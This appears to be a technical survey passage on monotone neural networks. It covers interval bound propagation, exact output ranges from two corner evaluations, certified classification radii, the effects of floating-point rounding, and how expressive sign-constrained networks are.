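Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes lower and upper limits through the network one layer at a time. For a unit that computes w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ + b before its activation, IBP finds the sum's lower limit by using the lower limit of zₖ where wₖ is positive and the upper limit where wₖ is negative. It makes the opposite choices for the sum's upper limit, then applies the activation to both limits.

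On the example network with both inputs between 0 and 1, the steps are:

- 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, so h₁ lies in [0, 2].
- x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, so h₂ lies in [0, 2].
- y lies between 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

This is the exact range, and IBP always finds it when the output is sign-consistent with every input. The proof assigns each unit the sign of its paths to the output. Any unit that an input reaches has only one such sign, because if the unit had paths of both signs to the output, so would the input. Units that no input reaches are constant, so their lower and upper limits are equal.

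At the low corner, every positive unit equals its IBP lower limit and every negative unit equals its IBP upper limit. This holds for the inputs because of how we chose the corner. If it holds for one layer, it also holds for the next. A positive unit in the next layer has positive weights from positive units, which are at their lower limits, and negative weights from negative units, which are at their upper limits. IBP uses these same values to compute the unit's lower limit, so the unit equals that limit at the low corner. The same argument applies to a negative unit with the limits swapped. The output is positive, so its IBP lower limit is f(a). Repeating the argument from the high corner shows that its upper limit is f(b).

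IBP and the two corners therefore give the same interval for a sign-consistent network, although Fingerhut and colleagues found two plain evaluations about ten times faster. For other networks, corner evaluations can give an interval that is too narrow, and IBP can give one that is too wide. In the example network, the output z = h₁ − h₂ is undetermined in x₁. Its exact range is [−1, 4/3], with the maximum at (1, 2/3), which is not a corner. Evaluating all four corners gives [−1, 1], and IBP gives [−2, 2]. IBP's interval always contains the exact range but equals it only in special cases. The two-corner method gives the exact range for every monotone function, including those that fail the sign check, but can miss part of the range for other functions.

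### Using the limits of hidden units in auctions

In a network with non-negative weights, each hidden unit is the output of a smaller monotone network, so the same two evaluations give the exact range of every hidden unit. Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, use this in auctions that sell many items at once, such as radio spectrum licences. They train one network per bidder to estimate the value of any bundle of items. Each input is 1 if the bundle contains the corresponding item and 0 otherwise, and the weights are non-negative because an extra item should never make a bundle less valuable.

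The auctioneer looks for the allocation with the highest total value. Each network reaches its maximum when its bidder gets every item, but two bidders cannot get the same item. This constraint links the networks' inputs, so the sum of the separate maxima is only an upper bound on the total value.

Finding the best allocation means solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program uses two on-off variables for each hidden unit, and tight limits on the units' values make it faster to solve. In these networks, a unit's values at the all-zeros and all-ones inputs are its exact limits. If the limits show that a unit is always zero, for example, its variables can be dropped. In tests, Weissteiner and colleagues solved these programs faster than those for ordinary ReLU networks, even though the ReLU programs need only half as many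 on-off variables.

### How restrictive exact interval bounds are

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out when IBP is exact for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another and have no activations. Let each input xⱼ vary by up to εⱼ in either direction. The output then varies around its central value by a radius, which is half the width of its range. The exact radius and the IBP radius are

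exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where |W| replaces each entry of W by its absolute value. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so paths of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, so nothing cancels. For example, (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) equals 2x₁, which has a radius of 2 when both inputs vary by 1, but IBP gives a radius of 4.

For two layers, the formulas agree for every input box if and only if, for each output i and input j, the products of the weights along the paths from j to i are all at least zero or all at most zero. This is because the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only when no two terms have opposite signs. This sign-consistency condition from the previous section is therefore necessary as well as sufficient in a linear network. IBP can still be exact on a particular box for a ReLU network that violates the condition,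 for instance because a unit responsible for the violation is inactive throughout the box.

The condition greatly limits how different outputs can respond to the inputs. In a network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit with nonzero weights to all four, each weight appears twice in the product of the four paths through the unit. That product is therefore positive, so an even number of the paths are negative and the signs of three determine the fourth. In a layer with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, any two outputs therefore respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. Choosing the signs for one row and one column of the product matrix fixes all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 when d = 10.

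The outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ break this rule because x₁ has the same sign in both and x₂ has opposite signs. A network can still compute both and keep IBP exact if some of its weights are zero, so that no hidden unit connects both inputs to both outputs. Mao and colleagues assume no such zeros in their count.

Networks without sign constraints are far from meeting the condition. Mao and colleagues measure the gap by tightness, the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. For a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times as wide as the exact one. The gap grows with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses layers that only rotate or reflect their input. With 100 units per layer, each layer widens the IBP interval by a factor of about 8. After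 five layers, the interval is about 32,000 times as wide as the original, but the exact range is only about 8 times as wide, because five such layers amount to a single rotation or reflection.

Training can close the gap, but at a price. Mao and colleagues compared networks that classify small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, using several training methods. Because exact ranges are hard to compute for ReLU networks, they measured tightness for very small changes around each image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier proved that the network gives the right answer under every allowed change:

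| Training method | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only (PGD) | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| Weak IBP penalty (IBP-R) | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| Full IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial examples only (PGD) | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| Weak IBP penalty (IBP-R) | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
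| Full IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Training on IBP intervals made them almost exact without any explicit constraint on the signs, but these networks had the lowest accuracy. For the smaller change, the weak penalty gave better accuracy and more certified images. Its intervals were about 30 times too wide, but a slower and more precise verifier supplied the proofs. Exact intervals are therefore not necessary for robustness, though they allow proofs with little computation. In image classification, the loss of accuracy from making intervals exact is large. The loss should be smaller where the true relationship is itself monotone, as with debt and credit risk.

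### Linear bounds on non-negative networks

Many verifiers improve on IBP by enclosing each activation between two straight lines, which preserves some of the links between units. The best lines for a single unit need not be the best for the network. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same lines are best for both if each column of the first weight matrix has a single sign and all later weights are non-negative. Their rule picks the lines closest to the curve, provided that the upper line touches the activation at the upper end of the unit's input interval and the lower line touches it at the lower end. No other choice of lines then gives a narrower output interval.

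The corner theorem explains why the bounds are exact. In such a network, all units reach their largest values together at the high corner, where the line bounding each activation from above touches it. The upper bound therefore equals the actual output there, and the lower bound equals the actual output at the low corner. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the network simplifies to 12 times the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The method returns [1.430, 10.570], and evaluating the network at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) gives the same two numbers.

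A general-purpose verifier that uses different linear bounds can miss the exact range. On a non-negative network with five layers of 100 units, Zhang and colleagues used their rule to prove that digit images keep their label when each pixel changes by up to 0.0091, on average across images. Three existing methods gave averages between 0.0064 and 0.0071 on the same network.

### Rounding

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. An operation is correctly rounded if its result is the exact answer rounded to a number that the computer can store. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, although it may make them equal. A correctly rounded sum therefore does not fall when one of its terms rises, and neither does a correctly rounded product of an input and a fixed non-negative weight when the input rises. If the weight is negative, the product does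 not rise when the input rises.

If the computer always adds the terms in the same order, the sign argument also applies to the rounded network. The computed outputs at the two corners are then the smallest and largest that the computer can produce for any stored input in the box, so there is no need to estimate rounding errors. ReLU involves no rounding, but software only approximates sigmoid and tanh, so with those activations the argument also requires that the approximation never decrease.

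The assumption about order matters. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers prove properties of an ideal network, while users run a version with rounded arithmetic whose order of operations may vary. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

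To show that this can be exploited, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each backdoor contained a unit that detects the precision or order of the arithmetic and, depending on what it detects, makes the network give wrong answers. In one setting, a network's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when the batch size changed from 1 to 10. Each of the ten verifier configurations they tested missed at least two of four such backdoors.

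They also prove that IBP encloses the running network's outputs if the order is fixed and IBP follows it. Otherwise there is no guarantee. This result supports the argument for the two-corner method under the same condition. The simplest way to meet the condition is to run both evaluations on the system that will be used, with the same software and batch size.

Sign constraints do not help if the order of summation varies. One of the detector units adds 512 ones and the number 2⁵³, and has a bias of −2⁵³. All its weights are positive, so a sign-constrained network could contain it. If the ones are added first, the result is 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. An evaluation at a corner could return 0 while a later run on the same input returns 512.

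On some hardware, even a fixed order is not enough. Graphics processors multiply matrices with special circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, that add several terms at once. They shift all the terms to line up with the largest, drop the digits that no longer fit, and adjust the result only at the end. Mikaitis (2023), in *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders*, proves that such a sum of four or more terms can fall when one term rises. On an Nvidia A100, he added eight ones to a ninth number:

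| Ninth number | Exact sum | Computed sum |
|---|---|---|
| 33,554,430 | 33,554,438 | 33,554,436 |
| 33,554,432 | 33,554,440 | 33,554,432 |

Raising the ninth number by 2, to 2²⁵, lowered the computed sum by 4, because at that size the circuit no longer keeps the digits that hold the ones. All the terms are positive, so a network with non-negative weights can run into the same problem. Mikaitis also proves that chains and trees of ordinary two-number additions are monotone, as are circuits that keep every digit until the end.

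*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) uses a theorem prover to confirm that tensor cores leave intermediate sums unadjusted, which causes this failure. Predicting their results takes detailed knowledge of the chip. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) models eleven processors and reports that an existing model of one of them, the V100, gave different results from the chip on some inputs.

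The safest way to get a guarantee that covers rounding is to run the network on a processor that rounds each addition separately and to fix the order of the additions. If the order has to vary, each layer needs a safety margin for rounding. The error in a sum of n terms is at most about n times the relative rounding error times the sum of the terms' absolute values. This bound is tiny for ordinary weights but large for the detector unit with 2⁵³. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, provided the total does not exceed the largest number the computer can store.

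## Turning output ranges into classification guarantees

A classifier with two classes often computes one score, f(x), and compares it with a threshold, t. An input is positive if f(x) > t and negative otherwise. Suppose f is monotone in some inputs and decreasing in all the others. The low corner a and the high corner b of an input box then show whether the decision can change anywhere inside it:

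- If f(a) > t, every input in the box is positive, because no score in the box is below f(a).
- If f(b) ≤ t, every input in the box is negative, because no score is above f(b).
- If f(a) ≤ t < f(b), the decision changes within the box, because a is negative and b is positive.

Exactly one of these cases applies to any box, so the test detects every possible change in classification and gives no false warnings. A test that uses a wider enclosure can give false warnings. If we already know that one input in the box is classified as positive, we only have to evaluate the low corner, or the high corner if that input is classified as negative.

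Suppose the example network has a threshold of 0. If two sensors read 0.8 and 0.2 and each may be off by up to 0.1, the score lies between 1.7 and 3.9, so the decision is positive for any error within that limit. If both sensors read 0.5, the range found earlier, from −0.8 to 0.6, includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the error can change the decision.

A final sigmoid makes no difference to the test, because a probability above 0.5 means a score above 0, and a probability above 0.9 means a score above log 9, or about 2.2.

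### The exact safe radius

The safe radius of an input is the largest ε for which the decision stays the same whenever each coordinate changes by less than ε. For an input classified as positive, let m(ε) be the lowest score in the box that extends ε in each direction, which is the score at the low corner. A larger box contains every smaller one, so m(ε) never rises as ε grows. The safe radius is therefore the smallest ε at which m(ε) is no longer above the threshold.

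At (0.8, 0.2), the example network has h₁ = 1.4, h₂ = 1.2 and y = 2.8. The output rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the worst corner is (0.8 − ε, 0.2 + ε). There,

h₁ = 2(0.8 − ε) − (0.2 + ε) = 1.4 − 3ε

h₂ = (0.8 − ε) − 3(0.2 + ε) + 1 = 1.2 − 4ε

y = (1.4 − 3ε) + 2(1.2 − 4ε) − 1 = 2.8 − 11ε

The formula holds until ε reaches 0.3, where h₂ becomes zero. The score reaches 0 before that, at ε = 2.8/11, so the safe radius is about 0.2545.

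In a large network, the formula changes every time a unit switches on or off. Bisection avoids formulas altogether. It starts with one radius that is safe and one that is too large, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the answer. Starting from 0 and 1, the first five steps are:

| ε | Worst corner | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.3, 0.7) | −1 | Too large |
| 0.25 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.05 | Safe |
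| 0.375 | (0.425, 0.575) | −0.725 | Too large |
| 0.3125 | (0.4875, 0.5125) | −0.5375 | Too large |
| 0.28125 | (0.51875, 0.48125) | −0.29375 | Too large |

The safe radius is between 0.25 and 0.28125. Fifteen more steps, each requiring one evaluation of the network, narrow this interval to a width of about one millionth.

The same search works for networks that are not monotone if IBP computes the worst score. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) prove that, for continuous, nondecreasing activations, the worst margin computed by IBP changes continuously and only gets worse as the box grows. Their search uses a faster method related to bisection and usually takes two to four steps. The resulting radius is exact for a sign-consistent score but may be too small for other networks.

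Inputs measured in different units need different tolerances. We can let coordinate j change by up to ε × rⱼ, where rⱼ is that coordinate's tolerance, and search for ε in the same way. If x₂ in the example may change twice as much as x₁, the worst score is 2.8 − 18ε, and the decision is safe for ε below about 0.156.

The safe radius also depends on the shape of the region. Near (0.8, 0.2), both hidden units are on and the network computes 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 1. For a linear score, the safe radius of a box is the score's distance from the threshold divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 4 + 7 = 11. For a Euclidean ball, the formula in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) divides the same distance by the length of the weight vector, here √65. The ball's safe radius is therefore about 0.347, larger than the box's.

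*Getting a-Round Guarantees* also distinguishes the ideal radius from the one a program computes, which rounding can make too large. With bisection, the radius to report is the largest one that passed. The network has been run at the corner for that radius, so the guarantee also covers rounding if the arithmetic meets the conditions in the previous section.

### A guarantee with no size limit

Suppose f is nondecreasing in every input, after changing the sign of any input in which it decreases. If p is positive, every x ≥ p is positive, because f(x) ≥ f(p) > t. If q is negative, every x ≤ q is negative. This one-sided guarantee needs no evaluations beyond the one that classified p or q, and it holds at any distance from that point. In the example, (0.8, 0.2) is positive, so every input with x₁ ≥ 0.8 and x₂ ≤ 0.2 is positive.

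For yes-or-no features, the guarantee is that a positive case stays positive when some of its features switch from 0 to 1, as *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes. This is useful against attackers who can only add content to a file.

The guarantee also makes decisions easier to justify. In *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, Tao (2025) discusses programs that decide whether an Amazon ad and an eBay ad are for the same product. Each input measures how similar the two ads are in one respect, such as name, description or price. Without monotonicity, a program could reject one pair and accept another that is no more similar in any respect, which would be hard to explain.

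Physicists use the guarantee in the trigger of LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. The trigger is software that decides in real time which particle collisions to keep. The physicists are especially interested in particles that travel far before decaying, but a classifier trained without constraints may reject them. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) presents a network whose score cannot fall as this distance, called the displacement, rises. According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), LHCb uses a network of this kind as the final step in selecting certain decays.

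*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (2023) reports that the trigger keeps a smaller share of the wanted decays at very high displacement, because the network is monotone in only some of its inputs. Monotonicity then guarantees the order of two scores only if the inputs agree in all the unconstrained features. A decay with a higher displacement can score lower if it also differs in those features.

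### Certifying a region from a few points

Several positive points together certify every input that at least one of them certifies. In the example, the points (0, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.6) have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so all three are positive. Because the score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, each point certifies the inputs with the same or a higher x₁ and the same or a lower x₂. Together, the three points certify 27% of the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The network classifies about 46% of the square as positive, and more points would certify more of this positive region.

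With yes-or-no features, a finite list of points can describe the whole positive region. *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* (2025) notes that a monotone function is fully determined by its minimal positive points, those that become negative if any single feature switches from 1 to 0. But the list can be long. A classifier that accepts an input when at least ten of twenty features are present has 184,756 minimal positive points.

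The method also works for a region chosen in advance. We cover the region with boxes and evaluate the network at the low corner of each. If it classifies all these corners as positive, it classifies the whole region as positive. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* uses this step to prove that a monotone function is at least some value η at every unsafe state of a system. In one example, a freeway model has 1,000 variables, each between 0 and 50, and a state is unsafe if any variable exceeds 40. Every unsafe state lies above at least one of the 1,000 points at which one variable is 40 and the others are 0, so checking those points is enough, whereas a grid with only two values per variable would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points.

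### Three or more ordered classes

If the classes have a natural order, such as grades or risk levels, a classifier can divide one monotone score into bands. The decision is then constant on a box exactly when the corners with the lowest and highest scores fall in the same band.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use this test to find which inputs settle a decision. In their example, a student has marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional project. The final score is the larger of the project mark and

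0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework,

and a score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0, which give a score of 9.5. To see whether the homework and project marks matter, we let both range from 0 to 10 and keep the others fixed. The low corner has a score of 9 and the high corner has a score of 10, so both earn an A. The quiz and exam marks therefore guarantee the A on their own. If we let the quiz mark range from 0 to 10 instead, the low corner drops to a C, so that mark does matter.

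The procedure tries the inputs one at a time, using two evaluations for each. It does not require access to the weights, but the classifier must be known to be monotone.

### Classes without an order

Most classifiers with several classes compute one score per class and choose the highest. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) describes the usual way to prove that the choice is the same throughout a box, which is to check that the lower bound of the winning score exceeds the upper bound of every other score. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes a theorem of this kind, which reduces a claim about infinitely many inputs to a finite set of inequalities.

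Comparing the classes' output ranges is a safe test, but it can fail even when the decision never changes. Suppose two classes have scores 2x + 1 and x, with x between 0 and 2. Their exact ranges are [1, 5] and [0, 2], which overlap. But the first score minus the second is x + 1, so the first class always wins by at least 1. The test fails because it compares the first score at x = 0 with the second at x = 2, although x can't have both values at once.

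The same mistake leads to an underestimate of the safe radius. At x = 1, comparing the separate ranges proves that the first class wins only when ε < 2/3. The difference x + 1 stays positive until x falls to −1, so the exact safe radius is 2.

The remedy is to compute the range of the difference directly. Let vᵢ and vₖ be the rows of output weights for classes i and k, cᵢ and cₖ their biases, and h the vector of values in the last hidden layer. Then

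score i − score k = (vᵢ − vₖ) · h + (cᵢ − cₖ).

Subtracting class k's score from class i's gives a network with one output, whose final-layer weights are the difference between the two classes' rows. If this network passes the sign check, its value at the low corner is the smallest lead of class i over class k. With K classes, we repeat this for each of the K − 1 other classes. Each comparison gives a radius within which class i stays ahead, and the safe radius is the smallest of these.

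Mao and colleagues prove that such differences are enough to decide the question exactly. For continuous scores, class i wins everywhere in the box if and only if, for every rival, the maximum of the rival's score minus score i over the box is negative. If every maximum is negative, no rival ties or beats class i at any input. If one is not, the rival ties or beats class i at the input where that maximum occurs, which exists because the difference is continuous and the box is closed.

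### When the difference fails the sign check

Two monotone scores can have a difference that is not monotone. Suppose a classifier uses the hidden units of the example network to compute

s₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ + c and s₂ = h₁ + 2h₂.

Each score is sign-consistent with both inputs, but their difference is h₁ − h₂ + c, which is not. For inputs between 0 and 1, the ranges of h₁ − h₂ from the previous section give the last two rows of this table:

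| Method | Range of s₁ − s₂ | Proves that class 1 wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the separate exact ranges | [c − 6, c + 6] | c > 6 |
| Apply IBP to the difference | [c − 2, c + 2] | c > 2 |
| Find the exact range of the difference | [c − 1, c + 4/3] | c > 1 |

The second method, from Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues' *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), merges the subtraction into the last layer before computing that layer's bounds. This accounts for some of the dependence between the scores, but the resulting bounds can still be too wide. In a small example from Mao and colleagues, the rival's score is always at least 0.3 below the winner's, but the IBP bound only shows that it is at most 0.6 above.

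If IBP fails, we can cut the box into smaller ones and test each separately. For the scores 2x + 1 and x, cutting the range of x at 0.9 is enough, because the two score ranges then don't overlap on either part. With many inputs, this can take very many boxes. If there are only a few inputs for which we don't know whether the score difference increases or decreases, we only have to search over those. Otherwise, an exact answer requires a general verifier.

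How often the sign check succeeds depends on the classes. In a network with one hidden layer and all-positive first-layer weights, the difference of two scores passes only if one class has an output weight at least as large as the other's at every hidden unit. If every pair of classes passes, the classes form an order, and raising any input either leaves the decision unchanged or moves it up that order. This is reasonable for risk bands but not for handwritten digits, where a bright pixel in the centre favours 1 over 0 and a bright pixel on the left favours 0 over 1.

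Requiring the output weights to be non-negative does not help. Suppose the smallest output weight of a hidden unit h is −3. Adding 3 to that unit's weight for every class adds 3h to every score, so the softmax probabilities and the differences between scores stay the same. Shifting each hidden unit's weights in this way can make every output weight non-negative without changing any decision. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, cite a proof that a non-negative network with softmax has an equivalent unconstrained one. They also point out that an attacker can get a picture of a cat labelled "potato" by raising the potato score, without lowering the cat score.

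Fleshman and colleagues therefore replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. If a classifier's score is monotone, its answer has the two-corner guarantee. But choosing the class with the highest score still requires comparing scores, and the difference between two monotone scores may not be monotone. On images, they found only a limited benefit, mainly against attacks that aim for a wrong answer with high confidence.

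### Stable decisions can be wrong

All these guarantees ensure only that a decision stays the same, so the decision may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that accepts every input is monotone and has an unlimited safe radius everywhere, but it makes eight errors on a small set of labelled points that Tao gives. Even the best monotone classifier makes three errors on this set, because some negatively labelled points lie above positively labelled ones.

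Researchers therefore often combine the two properties in one measure. Nurlanov and colleagues set the radius to zero whenever the classifier gives the wrong answer, then average over all test images. For CIFAR-10, they express this average as a percentage of the largest change they considered, 8.8/255 per pixel:

| Training method | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.8% | 0.0002% |
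| IBP training with one radius for all images | 48.9% | 41.2% |
| Training with a separate radius for each image | 64.6% | 41.2% |

The ordinary network's figure is so low partly because IBP produces very wide intervals for such networks, so the figure may understate how stable its decisions are. The other two networks have the same average radius, but the one trained with a single radius misclassifies about half the images.

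Under the one-sided guarantee, a classifier that wrongly accepts an input also accepts every input above it, including any others it should reject. If the true labels are also monotone, a classifier that correctly accepts an input also correctly accepts every input above it. Checking the label of one accepted input by hand can then confirm the decision for the whole region above it.

Whether the true labels are monotone depends on the application and cannot be determined from the network's weights. Tao proves that if they are not, any method that reliably finds the monotone classifier with the fewest errors on n points must look up a number of labels proportional to n, even with only one input. Accepting up to twice the minimum number of errors, on average, can greatly reduce this number. With one input, it then grows only with the logarithm of n. With more inputs, it also grows with the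 size of the largest group of points in which none lies above another, since the label of one such point gives no information about the others.

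## Choosing activations and training a sign-constrained network

The two-corner method requires a monotone network, and networks trained without constraints rarely pass the sign check. The usual remedy is to flip the sign of any input whose increase should lower the output, then keep the weights non-negative throughout training. With ReLU activations, however, this restricts the network far more than monotonicity requires.

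### Non-negative weights and ReLU give only convex functions

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Linear functions and ReLU are convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying ReLU to a convex function, because ReLU is convex and nondecreasing. Applying these rules layer by layer shows that every unit in a ReLU network with non-negative weights, including the output, is a convex function of the input.

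A convex function of one input can't rise and then level off, because its slope never decreases as the input rises. Many monotone relationships level off. For example, a tenth missed payment probably adds less to a borrower's risk than the first.

Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of √x on the interval from 0 to 1. Any non-negative ReLU network, whatever its size, misses this curve by at least 1/8 somewhere. To see why, suppose a convex function N were always less than 1/8 away. Then N(0) < 1/8 and N(1) < 9/8, and convexity gives

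N(¼) ≤ ¾N(0) + ¼N(1) < 3/32 + 9/32 = 3/8.

But √¼ = ½, so N(¼) would have to be above 3/8. The straight line x + 1/8 is within 1/8 of √x everywhere on [0, 1], so even with thousands of units the network cannot achieve a smaller maximum error than this line.

Representing a non-convex function requires either a different activation or negative weights in later layers. Negative weights in the first layer don't help, because linear functions are convex whatever the signs of their coefficients. The example network from the earlier sections is convex too.

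### Building a step from ReLU and its reflection

The reflected ReLU, −ReLU(−t) = min(t, 0), is flat on the right, whereas ReLU is flat on the left. Using one after the other gives

ReLU(min(x − 1, 0) + 1),

which is 0 for x below 0, equals x from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. This is the clipping function that failed the sign check when we wrote it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). In the new form, all its weights are positive, so it passes.

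Replacing x with αx makes the ramp steeper. With α = 100, the function climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.01, and as α grows it approaches a step. A sigmoid also approaches a step as we multiply its input by larger numbers. Steps are useful because a staircase with enough of them can follow any rising curve.

### From min-max networks to four layers

Sill's min-max networks (1997) use maxima and minima instead of the usual activations. As Mikulincer and Reichman describe them, these networks divide linear units with non-negative weights into groups, take the largest value in each group, and output the smallest of these values. Such a network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a box.

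One way to see this is to lay a grid over the box and give each grid point p a group that computes

max(f(p), f(p) + K(x₁ − p₁), …, f(p) + K(xₙ − pₙ))

for some large K. This equals f(p) whenever x ≤ p and climbs steeply once any coordinate of x exceeds that of p. At a grid point q, the group for q gives f(q). Groups for points above q give at least f(q), and the remaining groups give very large values, so the minimum is f(q). Between grid points, both f and the network lie between f's values at the low and high corners of the surrounding grid cell. A fine grid makes these two values nearly equal.

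For most inputs, a single linear unit determines the output, so a training step on one example adjusts only that unit. Runje and Shankaranarayana say that these networks are very difficult to train and that nobody uses them in practice. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), a companion to the credit study discussed earlier, a smooth version from 2024 fixed the problem.

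In 2010, Daniels and Velikova proved that ordinary networks with sigmoid units and non-negative weights can also approximate any continuous monotone function on a closed and bounded region. Their theorem allows up to k hidden layers for k inputs. Runje and Shankaranarayana reproduce the proof, which adds one input at a time:

- With one input, choose a series of heights and place a step at each point where f reaches the next height. This takes one hidden layer.
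- With two inputs, f reaches a height v along a curve x₂ = g(x₁). The curve falls, because a larger x₁ means that a smaller x₂ is enough. So −g is a monotone function of one input, and one hidden layer can approximate it. A second hidden layer then applies a step to x₂ − g(x₁). For f = x₁ + x₂, for example, g(x₁) = v − x₁.
- Each further input adds another layer in the same way.

A model with 20 inputs could therefore need 20 hidden layers. Mikulincer and Reichman reduced this to three hidden layers and an output layer for any number of inputs. Their network uses threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs plus a bias is at least zero, and 0 otherwise.

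The construction fits any finite set of distinct points p₁, …, p_N whose labels are consistent with monotonicity. It sorts the points so that their labels satisfy y₁ ≤ … ≤ y_N and, if two points with equal labels are ordered, the lower one comes first.

1. The first hidden layer compares each coordinate of the input x with the same coordinate of each point.
2. In the second layer, unit i is on if x is at least pᵢ in every coordinate.
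3. In the third layer, unit i is on if at least one of the second-layer units i, i + 1, …, N is on.
4. The output starts from zero and adds yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁ for every third-layer unit i that is on, with y₀ = 0.

At pⱼ, second-layer unit j is on and no later unit is, because pⱼ can't lie above a point that comes after it in the order. Third-layer units 1 to j are therefore on, and their contributions add up to yⱼ. All the weights are non-negative if the labels are, and an output bias allows for negative labels. Applying this construction to a fine grid approximates a continuous function, by the same argument as for min-max networks.

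Unconstrained networks need only one hidden layer to fit any data, but monotone threshold networks can need more. Suppose the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) have label 0 and (1, 1) has label 1. A hidden unit that is on at (0, 0) is on at all four points, so it adds the same constant to the output at each. Any other unit that is on at (1, 1) is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), depending on which input has the larger weight. The output's rise from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is therefore at most the sum of its rises from (0, 0) to the other two points. Both of those are zero, so the output can't rise to 1 at (1, 1). Mikulincer and Reichman's example leaves out (0, 0) and ignores the output bias. With a bias of −1, one hidden layer can fit their three points, so the example needs (0, 0) as well.

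A second hidden layer solves the problem. For instance,

ReLU(1 + min(x₁ − 1, 0) + min(x₂ − 1, 0))

is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points. Mikulincer and Reichman left open whether two hidden layers are always enough.

### How large a monotone network may have to be

The four-layer theorem guarantees that a network exists, but the network can be enormous. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, approximating it to within ε on [0, 1]ⁿ takes

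(n + 2)(L√n/ε)ⁿ

units in this construction. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 units with two inputs and about 10¹⁶ with ten.

Some of this size is unavoidable. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that a monotone threshold network needs at least N units in its first layer to fit N points that are in increasing order and all have different labels. Unconstrained threshold networks can fit N well-separated points with a number of units proportional to √N.

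They also found a monotone function that an unconstrained threshold network can approximate with polynomially many units in n, while a monotone network needs exponentially many for any error below ½. The proof uses Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates. A small circuit of AND and OR gates can replace any threshold unit whose weights are non-negative, so a small monotone network for the function would give a small circuit without NOT gates. Earlier results in circuit complexity rule out such a circuit.

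Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, extend the warning to units like ReLU. One of their examples is maximum-weight matching, which means choosing edges of a graph with the largest total weight such that no two share an endpoint. The best total is monotone and convex in the edge weights, so the difficulty is not a lack of convexity, and a classic algorithm finds it quickly. But any monotone ReLU network that computes it must be exponentially large, because the network would yield a linear program of similar size, and every linear program for this problem is exponentially large. Whether unconstrained networks also have to be that large is unknown.

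We can't infer from these worst cases how large a network a typical credit or medical model needs. In the benchmarks below, some monotone networks have only a few hundred or a few thousand parameters.

### Activations that level off on one side

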